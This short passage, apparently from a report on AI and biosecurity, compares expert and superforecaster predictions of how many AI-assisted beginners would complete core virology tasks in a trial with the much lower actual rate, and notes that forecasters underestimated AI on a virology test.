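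Expertise did not guarantee accurate forecasts in the one case with a clear result. Before Active Site's trial ended, the median virologist predicted that 40 percent of beginners with AI would finish the three core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16 percent, but only 5.2 percent did. On the virology test, forecasters had instead underestimated AI.
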